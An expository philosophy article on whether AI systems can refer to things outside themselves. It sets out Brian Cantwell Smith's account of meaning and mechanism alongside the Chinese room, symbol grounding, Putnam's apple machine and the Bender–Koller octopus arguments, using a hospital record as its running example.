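# Whether AI systems can refer to things outside themselves, and Brian Cantwell Smith's argument that they do not

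## What it means to refer, and what is being denied of machines

Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the particular thing it is about. People can refer to a neighbour, a city they have never visited, or a star. Philosophers of mind and language disagree about whether an AI system can do the same. The question is disputed because people design the symbols such a system works on and read the results, so the symbols may be about the world only because users take them to be. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1950–2025) worked on the problem for more than forty years and concluded that present AI systems do not refer to the world as people do.

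Suppose a hospital program stores the entry "patient 12 has a fever". Physically, the entry is a pattern of electrical charges in a memory chip. The patient is Ana Reyes, who is two floors up. Nothing in the pattern resembles her, and another program could use the same pattern for a share price. The facts that connect the entry to her lie outside the chip. A clerk gave her the number 12 and fastened a band with that number to her wrist. A sensor on her skin sends readings to the program. Nurses who read the entry go to her bed. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts makes the entry about her.

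In a late draft of *Computational Reflections*, Smith used a similar case, a computer monitoring someone's blood pressure. To say that the computer is doing this, he wrote, one has to interpret a pattern of bits as meaning something. Without any interpretation, the machine merely passes from one complicated physical state to another. The same draft still credits computing with "genuine" semantic relations to the world, that is, relations between symbols and what they stand for, so Smith did not infer that the machine's connection with the patient is a fiction.

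### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reference* (2003) defines reference as a relation between representational tokens, such as particular uses of a word, and objects or properties. Proper names are the standard example. In the hospital entry, "patient 12" works like a name. It refers to Reyes, and the rest of the entry attributes a fever to her, so whether the entry is true depends on her temperature. Programmers also use "reference" for a link from one memory location to another, but this is a different relation because both ends are inside the machine.

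Intentionality is a wider notion than reference. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as its closest synonym, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes it as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, properties and states of affairs. Intending to do something is only one case of it; hoping, remembering and believing are others. A thought can be about things distant in time, such as dinosaurs, or outside space and time, such as numbers. It can also be about something that doesn't exist, as when someone admires Sherlock Holmes. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, later observed that when somebody thinks of something, the thinker must exist but the thing need not. Reference, by contrast, requires something to refer to. If a typing error creates a hospital record for a patient who doesn't exist, the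 record appears to be about a patient but refers to nobody.

A road sign is about the town it names only because people make signs and agree on how to read them. Philosophers call this borrowed aboutness derived intentionality. A state or system has original intentionality when its aboutness is not borrowed, and the usual example is a person's belief, such as the belief that the town is near. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists pictures, signposts and words among the things whose intentionality seems to derive from the mind that produces them. The hospital entry seems to belong on that list. Derived intentionality is still real, because a sign can be wrong about where the town is and send a driver to the wrong place.

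What an expression picks out in a language (word reference) also differs from what a speaker uses it to pick out (speaker reference). Suppose a nurse misreads a wristband and says "patient 12 needs water" while looking at the man in the next bed. The words pick out patient 12, but the nurse is referring to the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open which kind of reference comes first. Terms may refer because speakers use them to refer, or speakers may be able to use them to refer because the terms already do. If the terms already refer, a machine could produce words that refer without itself referring to anything.

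Externalism about reference is the view that what a word or thought refers to depends partly on causal, historical or social facts outside the user's head. Much of its support comes from cases of people who know very little about what they refer to. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still ask "Who is Feynman?" and be asking about Feynman, although "a physicist" fits many people. Similarly, a nurse who has just started the night shift may know only a patient's number, but when she asks whether patient 12 has eaten, she is asking about Reyes. Many externalists explain this by the chain of speakers through which the label reached her. P. F. Strawson had proposed in 1959 that a speaker may rely on other people who have an identifying description, so reference can still depend on a description that she doesn't know herself.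 On either account, inspecting the nurse's brain alone would not show whom she means. If the same holds for machines, inspecting a program's memory would not settle what its symbols refer to.

### Four questions

Debates about whether machines refer often run together four questions:

1. Do the words in the system's output refer?
2. Do its internal states represent anything?
3. Does the system itself refer, as a speaker does?
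4. Does the system understand that there is something it refers to?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't require answering yes to the next. The name "Ana Reyes" on a hospital wristband refers to Reyes, or the band would be useless, but the machine that printed it doesn't keep track of her, and nobody supposes that it has her in mind. The same may be true of language models, the systems behind chatbots, though their case is harder. The article *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the idea that a chatbot's names refer derivatively, through the intentions behind its design. It rejects the philosopher Steffen Koch's proposal that the names refer through chains of communication going back to the people who wrote the training texts. On both accounts, the names refer because of people, and the chatbot doesn't need to mean anyone by them.

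Internal representation is also distinct from reference. The hospital program keeps a number that rises and falls with Reyes's temperature and sets off an alarm at 39 degrees. One can reasonably say that the number represents a temperature, even if the program never prints a word. But if someone moved the sensor to the man in the next bed, the number would follow his temperature just as well, so nothing about it singles out Reyes. Even a state that did single her out would be a state of one part of the system, and would not by itself show that the whole system refers to her. A car's fuel gauge, for example, represents the level in the tank, but we don't conclude from this that the car refers to its petrol.

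It is harder to find an uncontroversial case of a speaker who refers without understanding that there is something to refer to. A toddler who calls for her grandmother seems to refer to her well before the toddler could explain that her grandmother still exists when out of sight, or that one can be mistaken about her. Anyone who accepts this should allow that a machine, too, might refer to an object without grasping that there is an object to be right or wrong about. Smith had stricter requirements for taking an object as an object. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his requirement that whoever does so must also take itself "to be a knower".

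Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Smith's friend at the University of Toronto, said for the university's *In Memoriam* notice that chatbots "really do understand what they're saying", and that they do so in the same way as people. A proof that the word "Paris" in a chatbot's answer refers to Paris would not settle his disagreement with Smith, because the word could refer through other people's usage even if the chatbot had no notion of a city. But it is hard to see how a system could understand that it is referring to Reyes without referring to her.

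### What makes an object external

In a weak sense, anything outside a computer's casing is external to it, including the keyboard and the sensor on Reyes's skin. The dispute concerns a stronger sense, in which an object is external to a system if it exists independently of the system, can be out of the system's causal reach, and can differ from every description the system holds of it.

Reyes is independent of the program. She existed before the hospital bought it and would still exist if it were deleted, unlike a booking code that the program generates for its own use.

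Smith dwelt most on the condition of causal reach. He called something "effective" for a mechanism if either can affect the other here and now. When Reyes takes off the sensor and goes home, she stops being effective for the hospital's computer because no signal passes between them, but the stored entry is still about her. Smith argued that no physical barrier can block this kind of relation, and that a program simulating traffic in Bangalore would still be simulating it inside a lead vault or on Alpha Centauri. He could think about the Andromeda galaxy as he wrote, although any evidence that he was doing so would take more than two million years to get there.

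An externalist may answer that causes still matter, since Reyes once wore the sensor and light from Andromeda has reached the Earth. That is true, and Smith could accept it, because his point is about what acts on a mechanism at the time. Something that affected the mechanism in the past may not be affecting it now. His examples of future events and numbers are harder to explain by causes, because future events have not yet had a causal effect on anyone and numbers never will.

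The remaining condition, that the object can differ from every description of it, makes error possible. If the program had Reyes's birth date, blood group, address and temperature all wrong, the file would still be hers, and a nurse would call it a bad file on Reyes, not a good file on somebody else. If "Reyes" meant only "whoever fits this file", the errors could not be errors about her. Even an accurate description might not have fit its object. David Cameron was the British prime minister who called the Brexit referendum, but he would still have been David Cameron if he had not called it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain Kripke's argument that a name is not equivalent to a description of its bearer.

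Smith calls the relation of a representation to its object "deference". If the entry gives 39 degrees and Reyes's temperature is 37, the error is in the entry, so somebody has to change it. Hospital staff hold the program to that standard, but the program may not hold itself to it. It might compare two readings and flag a mismatch, but it would only be checking one representation against another. A critic can fairly ask what a nurse does differently when she fetches a second thermometer, and anyone who argues that machines fall short of people has to answer that.

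### Brian Cantwell Smith

Smith grew up in Canada, India and the United States and came to philosophy through programming. He left Oberlin College after two years and wrote software for physics laboratories. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) required a bachelor's degree for graduate study, and awarded him one after Patrick Winston, the head of its AI laboratory, examined him orally on the undergraduate computer science curriculum. His 1982 MIT thesis presented 3-LISP, a programming language whose programs can represent their own operation and act on it, which he called reflection. The work left him with unsolved problems about how signs in computing relate to what they signify, and he kept returning to them. He was a principal scientist at Xerox PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto, California, from 1981 to 1996, according to the University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith*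 page, and later taught at Indiana, Duke and Toronto. His first book was *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), which *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux* (Toribio, 1999) described as a search for a non-circular and non-reductive account of intentionality and computation. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguished "reckoning", at which machines excel, from "judgment", which he thought they lack. That book predates ChatGPT, but the University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026) reports that Güven Güzeldere, who had known Smith since his own student days at Stanford, told a memorial symposium that language models bear out the critique rather than make it obsolete. Smith died in September 2025, and MIT Press published *Computational Reflections* in May 2026.

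Smith held that computer systems have real semantic relations to people, places and numbers outside them, and that the facts about those things determine whether a system's output is correct. He denied that any AI system yet built takes its symbols to be about a world, or holds itself to representing that world correctly.

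## The argument that a machine's meaning is borrowed from its users

Many philosophers have been much less willing than Smith to grant that a computer's symbols have meaning of their own. They think the hospital's entry is about Ana Reyes only because people treat it that way, and that running the program does nothing to make it about her. Four thought experiments support this view. They involve a man who answers questions in Chinese without knowing the language, a learner who has only a Chinese dictionary, an ant that traces a face in the sand, and an octopus that taps into a telegraph cable. The four arguments rest on different premises, so a reply to one may not answer the others, although people often treat them as versions of one argument.

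### Running a program without understanding it

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but such a program could use stored information about restaurants to answer that he didn't. Supporters of "strong AI" held that the machine literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that it understood nothing.

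He imagined himself in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching some characters with others by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters, and he follows the rules and passes characters back. Unknown to him, they call what they send in "questions" and what he returns "answers". Eventually the rules become so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still has no idea that any of them concern hamburgers. When the same people question him in English he answers equally well, and this time he knows what the words mean. The argument can be set out in four steps:

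1. The man does everything a computer does when it runs the program.
2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. So running this program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. Nothing here depends on the details of the program, so running a program is never enough for understanding, or for any other kind of intentionality.

Searle later shortened this to three premises: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone is not enough for content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls this version a "derivation from axioms."

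Searle also concluded that whatever intentionality computers seem to have lies in the minds of the people who program and use them. The four steps don't establish this by themselves, because a computer's physical make-up might supply what its program lacks. He answered that defenders of strong AI cannot appeal to the make-up of a particular computer, since the same program could run on water pipes or, in an example from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Searle thought that machines can think, since brains are machines, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain would think too. Whether other materials could have those powers is a question for science, like whether photosynthesis needs the chemistry of chlorophyll.

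In his Chinese room argument, Searle denied that the man in the room, or a computer in the man's place, understands the Chinese word for "hamburger" or means anything by it. He could still accept that the word refers to hamburgers in Chinese, whoever copies it out, so the argument is not really about whether words refer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies the argument's wider target as functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles and not by the stuff that plays those roles. A functionalist can reply that the man in the room is only one component, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the store of characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese, just as a person can understand English though no single neuron does.

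Searle answered this "systems reply" by imagining that the man memorises everything and does all the work in his head, without the room. The whole system is then inside him. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either.

That last step is doubtful, because the man's head might run two systems, only one of which understands Chinese. A laptop can run a chess program and a spreadsheet at the same time on the same processor, and the chess program may have no access to the sales figures in the spreadsheet. Searle considered this possibility and replied that the two systems would not be remotely alike. The English-speaking one, he said, knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But that describes how the characters look to the man, and the dispute is about whether there is a second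 point of view. Searle's better objection was that the only evidence for the second system is that the answers are good, and the room was supposed to show that good answers are not enough. He added that a similar standard would let us credit a stomach with understanding, since we can describe digestion as information processing.

In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (2009), the philosopher Vincent Müller agrees with the critics that Searle's claim about the whole system does not follow from his claim about the man. But he thinks the room shifts the burden of proof to those who believe that the system understands Chinese. They have to explain how it does so when the part that handles the symbols does not. Müller also observes that Searle's comparison credits the machine with too much, because the man understands his English instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and wants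 to learn it, while a processor has no such knowledge or wishes.

### Symbols explained by other symbols

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad saw the Chinese room as one example of a general difficulty and asked how a computer's symbols could be grounded. In this debate, a symbol is grounded if something other than an outside interpreter connects it to what it stands for.

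He defined a symbol system strictly, as a set of physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, with explicit rules for combining them. The rules also consist of tokens, and they operate on the shapes of tokens regardless of what the tokens mean. Somebody must also be able to give the whole system a consistent interpretation. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition because, although it behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", nothing inside it states that rule.

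Harnad then imagined someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters leads only to other strings. If Chinese is the learner's second language, the task is extremely hard but perhaps possible, because code-breakers do something similar by relying on a first language and on their experience of the world. If Chinese is to be the learner's first language, Harnad thought it impossible. A library of Chinese novels wouldn't help, since it would contain only more strings. His argument comes to this:

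1. The rules of a symbol system operate on the shapes of tokens, and those shapes are arbitrary: nothing about the shape of "horse" connects it with horses.
2. Inside a pure symbol system, whatever explains one token is another token.
3. Tokens that only other tokens explain have no meaning, unless some of them get a meaning from another source.
4. So if the tokens of a pure symbol system mean anything, they do so because people outside it interpret them.

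The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport offers a theory in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind* that conflicts with the third step. He calls it "syntactic semantics" because it explains meaning (semantics) through relations among symbols (syntax). It starts from the principle that a thinker has direct access only to internal representatives of external objects. When someone looks at a tree, light reaches the eyes, neurons fire, and roughly a tenth of a second later the brain has combined the two eyes' different views into one image. So when the person connects the word "tree" with a tree, they are connecting a word in the head with an image in the head. A computer can have connections of that kind too. We usually understand one set of symbols through another that we already understand, and Rapaport holds that this process ends with symbols that we understand through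 their connections with one another. On his view, if algorithms can produce cognition, anything that runs them really thinks.

Rapaport is right that nobody gets outside his own head to compare a word with a thing, but reference may not depend on what a thinker has access to. Suppose a second hospital runs an identical program, and its patient 12 has the same age, temperature and treatment as Reyes. The symbols are connected in the same way in both computers, but one record is about Reyes and the other is about a stranger. Internal connections therefore cannot determine which patient a record is about. Rapaport could accept this, since he suggests that knowing and perceiving may fall outside cognition because they depend on how the world is. His theory is then an account of how a system could understand its symbols, but the reference of those symbols still needs explaining.

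### Words without contact with things

Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) opens with an ant crawling across sand. By chance, its trail looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't intend to draw anyone. Putnam says it hasn't depicted him, so likeness is not enough for reference. Words don't resemble what they refer to, so they must refer in some other way.

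Putnam next considered a machine that talks about apples well enough to pass for a person in conversation. It has no eyes, hands or other way to perceive or handle apples. People go from seeing an apple to saying "there's an apple", and from saying "I'll buy some apples" to buying them, but the machine can do neither. Two such machines, connected to each other, could keep talking about apples even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam saw no more reason to say that the machine's words refer to apples than that the ant's trail refers to Churchill.

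He used the case in a larger argument that we cannot be brains in a vat, deceived by electrical signals about everything around us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls its main premise a "causal constraint" on reference. Applied to the machine, the argument is short:

1. A term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between the two.
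2. The machine's word "apple" has no appropriate causal connection to apples.
3. So the machine's word does not refer to apples.

One objection is that the machine is connected to apples through its programmers, who have seen and eaten them. Putnam considered this connection too weak, because the machine would talk the same way if apples ceased to exist. As a test of whether a single word refers, this is too strict. If the Andromeda galaxy had vanished a million years ago, astronomers would still talk about it as they do now, and they would still be referring to it. Putnam could reply that astronomers learned other words, such as "light" and "telescope", in the presence of the things themselves, while the apple machine has no such words. Whether borrowing from other speakers could make up for this is discussed later, in relation to language models.

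Another difficulty is what counts as "appropriate" in the premise. The metal is one cause of people's use of "gold", but so are jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks, which the word doesn't refer to. According to Müller, Putnam's later criticism of his own causal theory shows that the account must include the speaker's desire to refer to that metal by that word. If that is correct, a machine could have plenty of contact with apples and still not refer to them, because it has no desire to refer to anything.

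Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It can manage small talk, and when A describes how to build a coconut catapult, it can reply with vague praise because B has responded to similar messages that way. Then a bear attacks A, who asks for help in defending herself with sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick and doesn't know which objects the words refer to, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't help.

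By "form" they meant the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. By "meaning" they meant the relation between those forms and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argued as follows:

1. To learn meaning is to learn how forms relate to communicative intents.
2. A system that learns only from text receives forms without the intents.
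3. The forms alone do not contain enough information to recover the relation.
4. So such a system cannot learn meaning.

This argument is not specifically about computers. The octopus is a clever animal that presumably has its own thoughts about water and fish, but it doesn't have the right evidence about English. Searle, by contrast, holds that a computer lacks what it takes to have thoughts at all.

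Critics dispute the third premise. People write about the world, so patterns in their writing carry information about it, and a learner with enough text might work out a good deal of it. Current chatbots readily give sensible advice about bears, which seems to count against the limit that the bear example suggested. A defender of Bender and Koller can reply that advice about bears is common in the text chatbots learn from, while the octopus had seen none, and that giving good advice doesn't show that one knows what a bear is. The second point is fair, but it also means that the octopus's failure to help was never good evidence that it lacked meaning. Bender and Koller's defender can still claim that text does not contain the relation between words and things, but deciding whether that is true requires an account of what grasping the relation involves.

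### Whether sensors only add more symbols

Some of Searle's critics proposed putting the computer in a robot, with a television camera for seeing and arms and legs for acting. Searle noted that this gives up the idea that cognition is only symbol manipulation, since it adds causal relations with the outside world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and just has more characters and rules to work with. Similarly, when the sensor on Reyes's skin sends the hospital's computer a "39", the program has one more symbol to process.

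This answer is more convincing about understanding than about reference. The man may not know where a character comes from, but the character is still causally linked to the hamburger in front of the camera. If externalists are right, such a link can help determine what the character stands for even if he never learns of it.

The robot reply also challenges the first step of Searle's argument, that the man does everything the machine does. In Searle's version, the robot turns light from the hamburger into characters before they reach the man. This requires turning light into an electrical signal, a physical process that no one can carry out by following rules for symbols. So the man no longer does everything the robot does, and his failure to understand is weaker evidence about the robot than it was about Schank's computer. Searle would say that a camera doesn't understand anything either,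 but the whole robot might understand even if none of its parts do. His answer to the systems reply has the same gap.

Harnad agreed with Searle that plugging a camera into a finished symbol system would not be enough. The hard part is picking out the objects that the symbols refer to, and an image in a camera means "horse" only to someone who interprets it. He proposed to build the symbols up from the senses instead:

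- The system first keeps copies of the shapes that objects cast on its sensors. With these it can judge whether two inputs are alike, but it can't yet say what either of them is.
- From these copies it extracts the features that separate one category from others, such as horses from mules and donkeys. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections.
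- The name "horse" is then attached to whatever the detector picks out, and names combine into descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra at first sight.

According to the commentary *Grounding analog computers*, the relation to the physical environment is what matters in this proposal. A copy does not acquire a meaning of its own by being analogue, because people impose interpretations on continuously varying quantities just as they do on digital ones. Harnad kept to the same division in *Language Writ Large* (2024), a later discussion of language models, which distinguishes a test of linguistic ability alone from a test that also ties language to physical and sensory experience.

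Harnad's examples are categories, though, and a fever detector would respond to any feverish patient, not to Reyes in particular. It is also unclear what counts as a mistake. Suppose a horse detector responds to some donkeys in poor light. It may have misidentified the donkeys, or its state may mean "horse or donkey in poor light", in which case it has made no mistake. If a trainer's corrections decide the matter, the standard of success comes from a person. The AI researcher Luc Steels announced in 2008 that robots communicating with one another had solved the grounding problem. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, made this objection to Steels, arguing that the programmers had set the goal of communicative success and chosen the settings that achieved it. One reply is that parents correct children too, and nobody concludes that a grown woman's word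 "horse" still borrows its meaning from her mother.

### Whether human intentionality is original

Daniel Dennett went further and denied that anyone's intentionality is original. *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) describes a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state, which we naturally say means "quarter here". If a metal slug produces the same state, the machine has made an error. Suppose someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the new owners use it to accept a local coin of the same size and weight, which also produces that state. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the state now indicates the Panamanian coin, and accepting an American quarter would be an error, because the state's meaning depends on what people use the machine for.

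Searle and others would agree about the drinks machine and say that people are different. Dennett answered with another story, in which someone wants to survive in hibernation until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule. Since nobody can foresee the dangers, the robot has to find its own energy, make plans and deal with other robots. All its goals come from its builder's wish to survive, so by Searle's standard its intentionality is derived, however sophisticated it becomes. But evolutionary biologists describe human bodies in much the same way, as vehicles that natural selection has shaped to preserve genes. Our goals and the functions of our brain states come from that process. Dennett concluded that if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.

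One objection is that the comparison uses "derived" in two senses. The robot's builder has purposes to lend it, while natural selection has no purposes and interprets nothing. If a mindless process produced our intentionality, nobody lent it to us, which is what people mean when they call it original. This seems right, but it doesn't restore the contrast with machines that Searle wanted. If a mindless process can produce original intentionality in animals, someone has to explain why a similar process, such as trial and error in training, couldn't produce it in a machine. Searle could point to the causal powers of brains, but he didn't say what those powers are.

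Searle had a different worry, that if aboutness depended on interpretation, people could treat hurricanes as having minds and one another as having none. He quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy's remark that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and replied that a theory with that consequence is false, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. Dennett can agree that people differ enormously from thermostats and explain the difference by what people can do, as long as he denies that there is a further fact about whose intentionality is original. If he is right, showing that a machine's intentionality is derived would not show that it falls short of ours, though it might fall short for other reasons, as the drinks machine's clearly does.

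### Whether the grounding problem is well posed

Müller suggested that the grounding problem may require something of computation that the definition of computation rules out. He distinguished three levels for describing a computer. At the physical level, charges or toothed wheels affect one another. At the syntactic level, these states count as tokens, such as 0s and 1s, and change according to an algorithm. At the symbolic level, the tokens stand for numbers, words or patients. One can describe the same circuit as performing a logical operation or as adding binary digits, and it runs identically either way, so a computer doesn't need a symbolic level to work.

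The philosopher John Haugeland disagreed, arguing that we can make sense of a processor executing a program only if the processor responds to its instructions as meaningful. Müller replied with Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and acting in accordance with it. A vending machine releases a can when someone inserts coins and presses a button, and no one needs to suppose that it understood an order.

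Müller asked how the mind's symbols could have acquired their meaning if the mind is a computer. If they were already meaningful when the computing began, the computing didn't make them so, and a newborn child must have meaningful symbols built in. If they were meaningless, the computer would have to acquire meanings without attention, interest or any desire to refer to something, because all of these are already about something. Müller concluded that this is impossible, so computation cannot be the source of meaning in either case. His argument supports Searle's conclusion, although he considered the demand that computing should ground its own symbols hopeless from the start.

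In his later article Müller applied this to the grounding literature and argued that several of its problems do not deserve attention. One is how to get meaningful symbols in a system that has no goals, either innate or supplied from outside. He argued that using a symbol with a meaning implies that one can use it rightly or wrongly, and that nothing counts as success for a system without goals. He thought researchers should work on what he called the easy problem, explaining and reproducing the behaviour and function of meaning in artificial agents. In his view the hard problem, how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, involved conscious experience and might itself be ill-formed. *Language Writ Large*, by contrast, treats the hard problem of consciousness as distinct from symbol grounding.

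Schweizer takes a similar view of computing in *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind*. Some defenders of the computational theory answer Searle by insisting that the symbols have one privileged interpretation. Schweizer considers this a serious mistake, since the great advantage of formal procedures is that they run without any appeal to meaning. Elsewhere, Schweizer suggests that the repeated failure to solve the grounding problem reveals a flaw in the mainstream position that created the problem.

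Müller's dilemma is a strong objection to the theory that minds are only computers. It has less force against a robot, which also has sensors, a body and a history, and might acquire something like goals from these rather than from its rules for symbols. Müller himself suggested that the mind may be a hybrid, with some computational parts and many non-computational ones. His easy problem also leaves out part of the debate, because even if a machine reproduced all the behaviour of a nurse discussing patient 12, we could still ask whether it was referring to Reyes. The whole dilemma also depends on defining computing without meaning. Smith rejected that definition because he denied that real computers are purely formal manipulators of symbols.

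### Which premise each argument needs

| Argument | Premise it cannot do without | What a camera or a body changes |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's room | Manipulating symbols by their shapes is not enough for understanding, whatever carries it out | Nothing, if the sensors only deliver more symbols to the same program |
| Harnad's dictionary | Symbols that only other symbols explain have no meaning of their own | The premise no longer applies if perception helps to fix what the symbols pick out |
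| Putnam's apple machine | Reference requires an appropriate causal connection, and the machine has none | The machine now has a connection, which may or may not be appropriate |
| Bender and Koller's octopus | Text alone does not contain the relation between words and what speakers mean by them | The learner gets other evidence about what speakers mean |

Harnad, Putnam, and Bender and Koller each argue that something is missing from what reaches the system, so supplying it would answer them at least in part. Bender and Koller allowed for this by limiting their claim to systems that learn from form alone. A language model that also learns from captioned photographs falls outside that claim, to the extent that the photographs show what the captions are about. Putnam's machine would need hands as well as eyes, because it also had no way to act on its talk about apples.

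Contact alone doesn't guarantee reference to the right thing, since the hospital's sensor would track any patient who wore it. If Müller is right that reference also requires a desire to refer, adding cameras won't enable a system to refer, because they can't give it that desire.

Searle's argument concerns the kind of process inside the machine, so giving the machine better input does not answer it. He granted that if a robot behaved just like a person, we could not resist crediting it with intentionality, but said we should stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. To answer him, a critic has to show either that a whole system can understand what its symbol-handling part does not, or that sensors and a body make the machine more than something that runs a program.

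## How computing separates a symbol from what it stands for

Searle and Harnad both start from a machine that responds only to the shapes of its symbols. Smith agreed that meanings don't cause anything to happen inside a computer, but he thought that a purely causal account leaves out half of what makes the device a computer. In the draft of *Computational Reflections*, he described computing as an interplay of meaning and mechanism. Mechanism is what the physical parts can do to one another. Meaning is the relation between those parts and what they are about, and it usually determines whether the machine has got something right. When the hospital's program stores 39 degrees for Ana Reyes, the mechanism consists of charges in a chip and circuits that respond to them, but whether the entry is correct depends on Reyes's temperature.

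### Numerals and numbers

Arithmetic is the simplest example. A numeral is a mark that stands for a number, so "5", "V" and the binary "101" are three numerals for the same number. A machine can write, copy or erase a numeral, but it can't do anything to the number five, which has no location or physical properties. A calculator that "adds two and three" therefore turns numerals for two and three into a numeral for five. Smith concluded that computers manipulate numerals rather than numbers.

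People move from numerals to numbers without noticing, so the distinction may look pedantic. Smith invented the name "trez" for the numeral "3" to make the step visible. A program that counts the letters in a list of three can't return the number three, so it returns trez. But the list has three letters, and it makes no sense to say it has trez letters.

The difference between a symbol and what it stands for matters when a program makes a mistake. Suppose a program that should list prime numbers prints "38". In base ten, this is a mistake, because thirty-eight is twice nineteen. In base eleven, the same two marks stand for three elevens plus eight, or forty-one, which is prime. To find the mistake, one therefore has to know which number the marks stand for and whether that number is prime, which examining the marks alone cannot reveal.

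Even the proven limits of computing depend on how marks relate to what they stand for. The best-known limit is that no machine can solve the halting problem, which is to work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Smith pointed out that the problem becomes trivial if any scheme for writing it down is allowed. If programs that stop were given even numerals and the rest odd ones, a machine would only have to check the last digit. Such a scheme isn't allowed, because no mechanical procedure could assign the numerals. This rule restricts how numerals may represent programs, so the theorem is partly about representation.

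### An adder with one mistake

Smith made the same point about error with a machine that adds binary numerals. It reads two numerals of equal length one column at a time, starting from the right. It has two states, one of which records a carried 1.

| State | Digits in the column | Digit it writes | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 0 and 0 | 0 | No carry |
| No carry | 0 and 1 | 1 | No carry |
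| No carry | 1 and 1 | 0 | Carry |
| Carry | 0 and 0 | 1 | No carry |
| Carry | 0 and 1 | 0 | Carry |
| Carry | 1 and 1 | 1 | Carry |

To add five and one, the machine receives 101 and 001. The right-hand column has two 1s, so it writes 0 and enters the carry state. The middle column has two 0s, so it writes 1 for the carry and leaves the carry state. The left-hand column has a 1 and a 0, so it writes 1. The result is 110, or six.

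Smith then drew a second machine, in which one transition ignores the carry and writes a 0. Suppose the fault is in the fourth row of the table, so that the machine writes 0 when it reads two 0s in the carry state. It now turns 101 and 001 into 100, which is four. Anyone who knows what the machine is for will say it is wrong.

Yet no part of the machine has failed, and it went through its states exactly as its table prescribes. Considered only as a device that turns some strings of digits into others, it works as well as the original but produces different strings. Its answer is wrong because its users take the strings to represent numbers, and five plus one is not four.

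If the draughtsman had made the same mistake in the blueprint, the second machine would match the blueprint and still get the sum wrong. The only reason to correct the blueprint would be a fact about numbers. This answers an engineer who might say that the second machine is wrong because it departs from the blueprint, which one can check without mentioning numbers.

In the draft's conclusion, Smith wrote that a machine whose states represent nothing is not computing at all. This is hard to reconcile with one of his own examples, a machine that reads a row of strokes and stops in one state if their number is odd and in another if it is even. The strokes needn't stand for anything, yet he granted that the machine computes whether their number is odd, provided that finding this out is its goal or its user's. A tree's rings match its age, but we don't say that the tree computes its age. A heart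 pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. Biologists explain why by the role of pumping in evolution, which is not a fact about how this heart works now. What counts as success for the machine or the heart therefore depends on something outside the local workings that explain what it does.

Whether the adder gets its sums right matters to the people who want them, but not to the adder, working or faulty. Searle could therefore accept the whole example, which shows only that a machine can be right or wrong about numbers.

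### Why most reference is not effective

In Smith's sense, a property is effective for a device that can respond to it. High voltage on a wire is effective for a circuit, and the weight of a shirt is effective for a set of scales. Having been sewn by someone's grandmother is not effective, because no switch could respond to that property as such. Smith gave this example and others, such as being a thousand miles from Abilene, and remarked that almost nothing is effective.

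A satellite navigation receiver that displays its distance from Abilene is not a counterexample, because it responds to radio signals arriving at its aerial and not to the distance itself. If someone broadcast false signals, it would display the wrong distance. The receiver uses something effective, the signals, to keep a number in step with something that isn't, the distance. Smith thought that every system with intentionality has to work this way.

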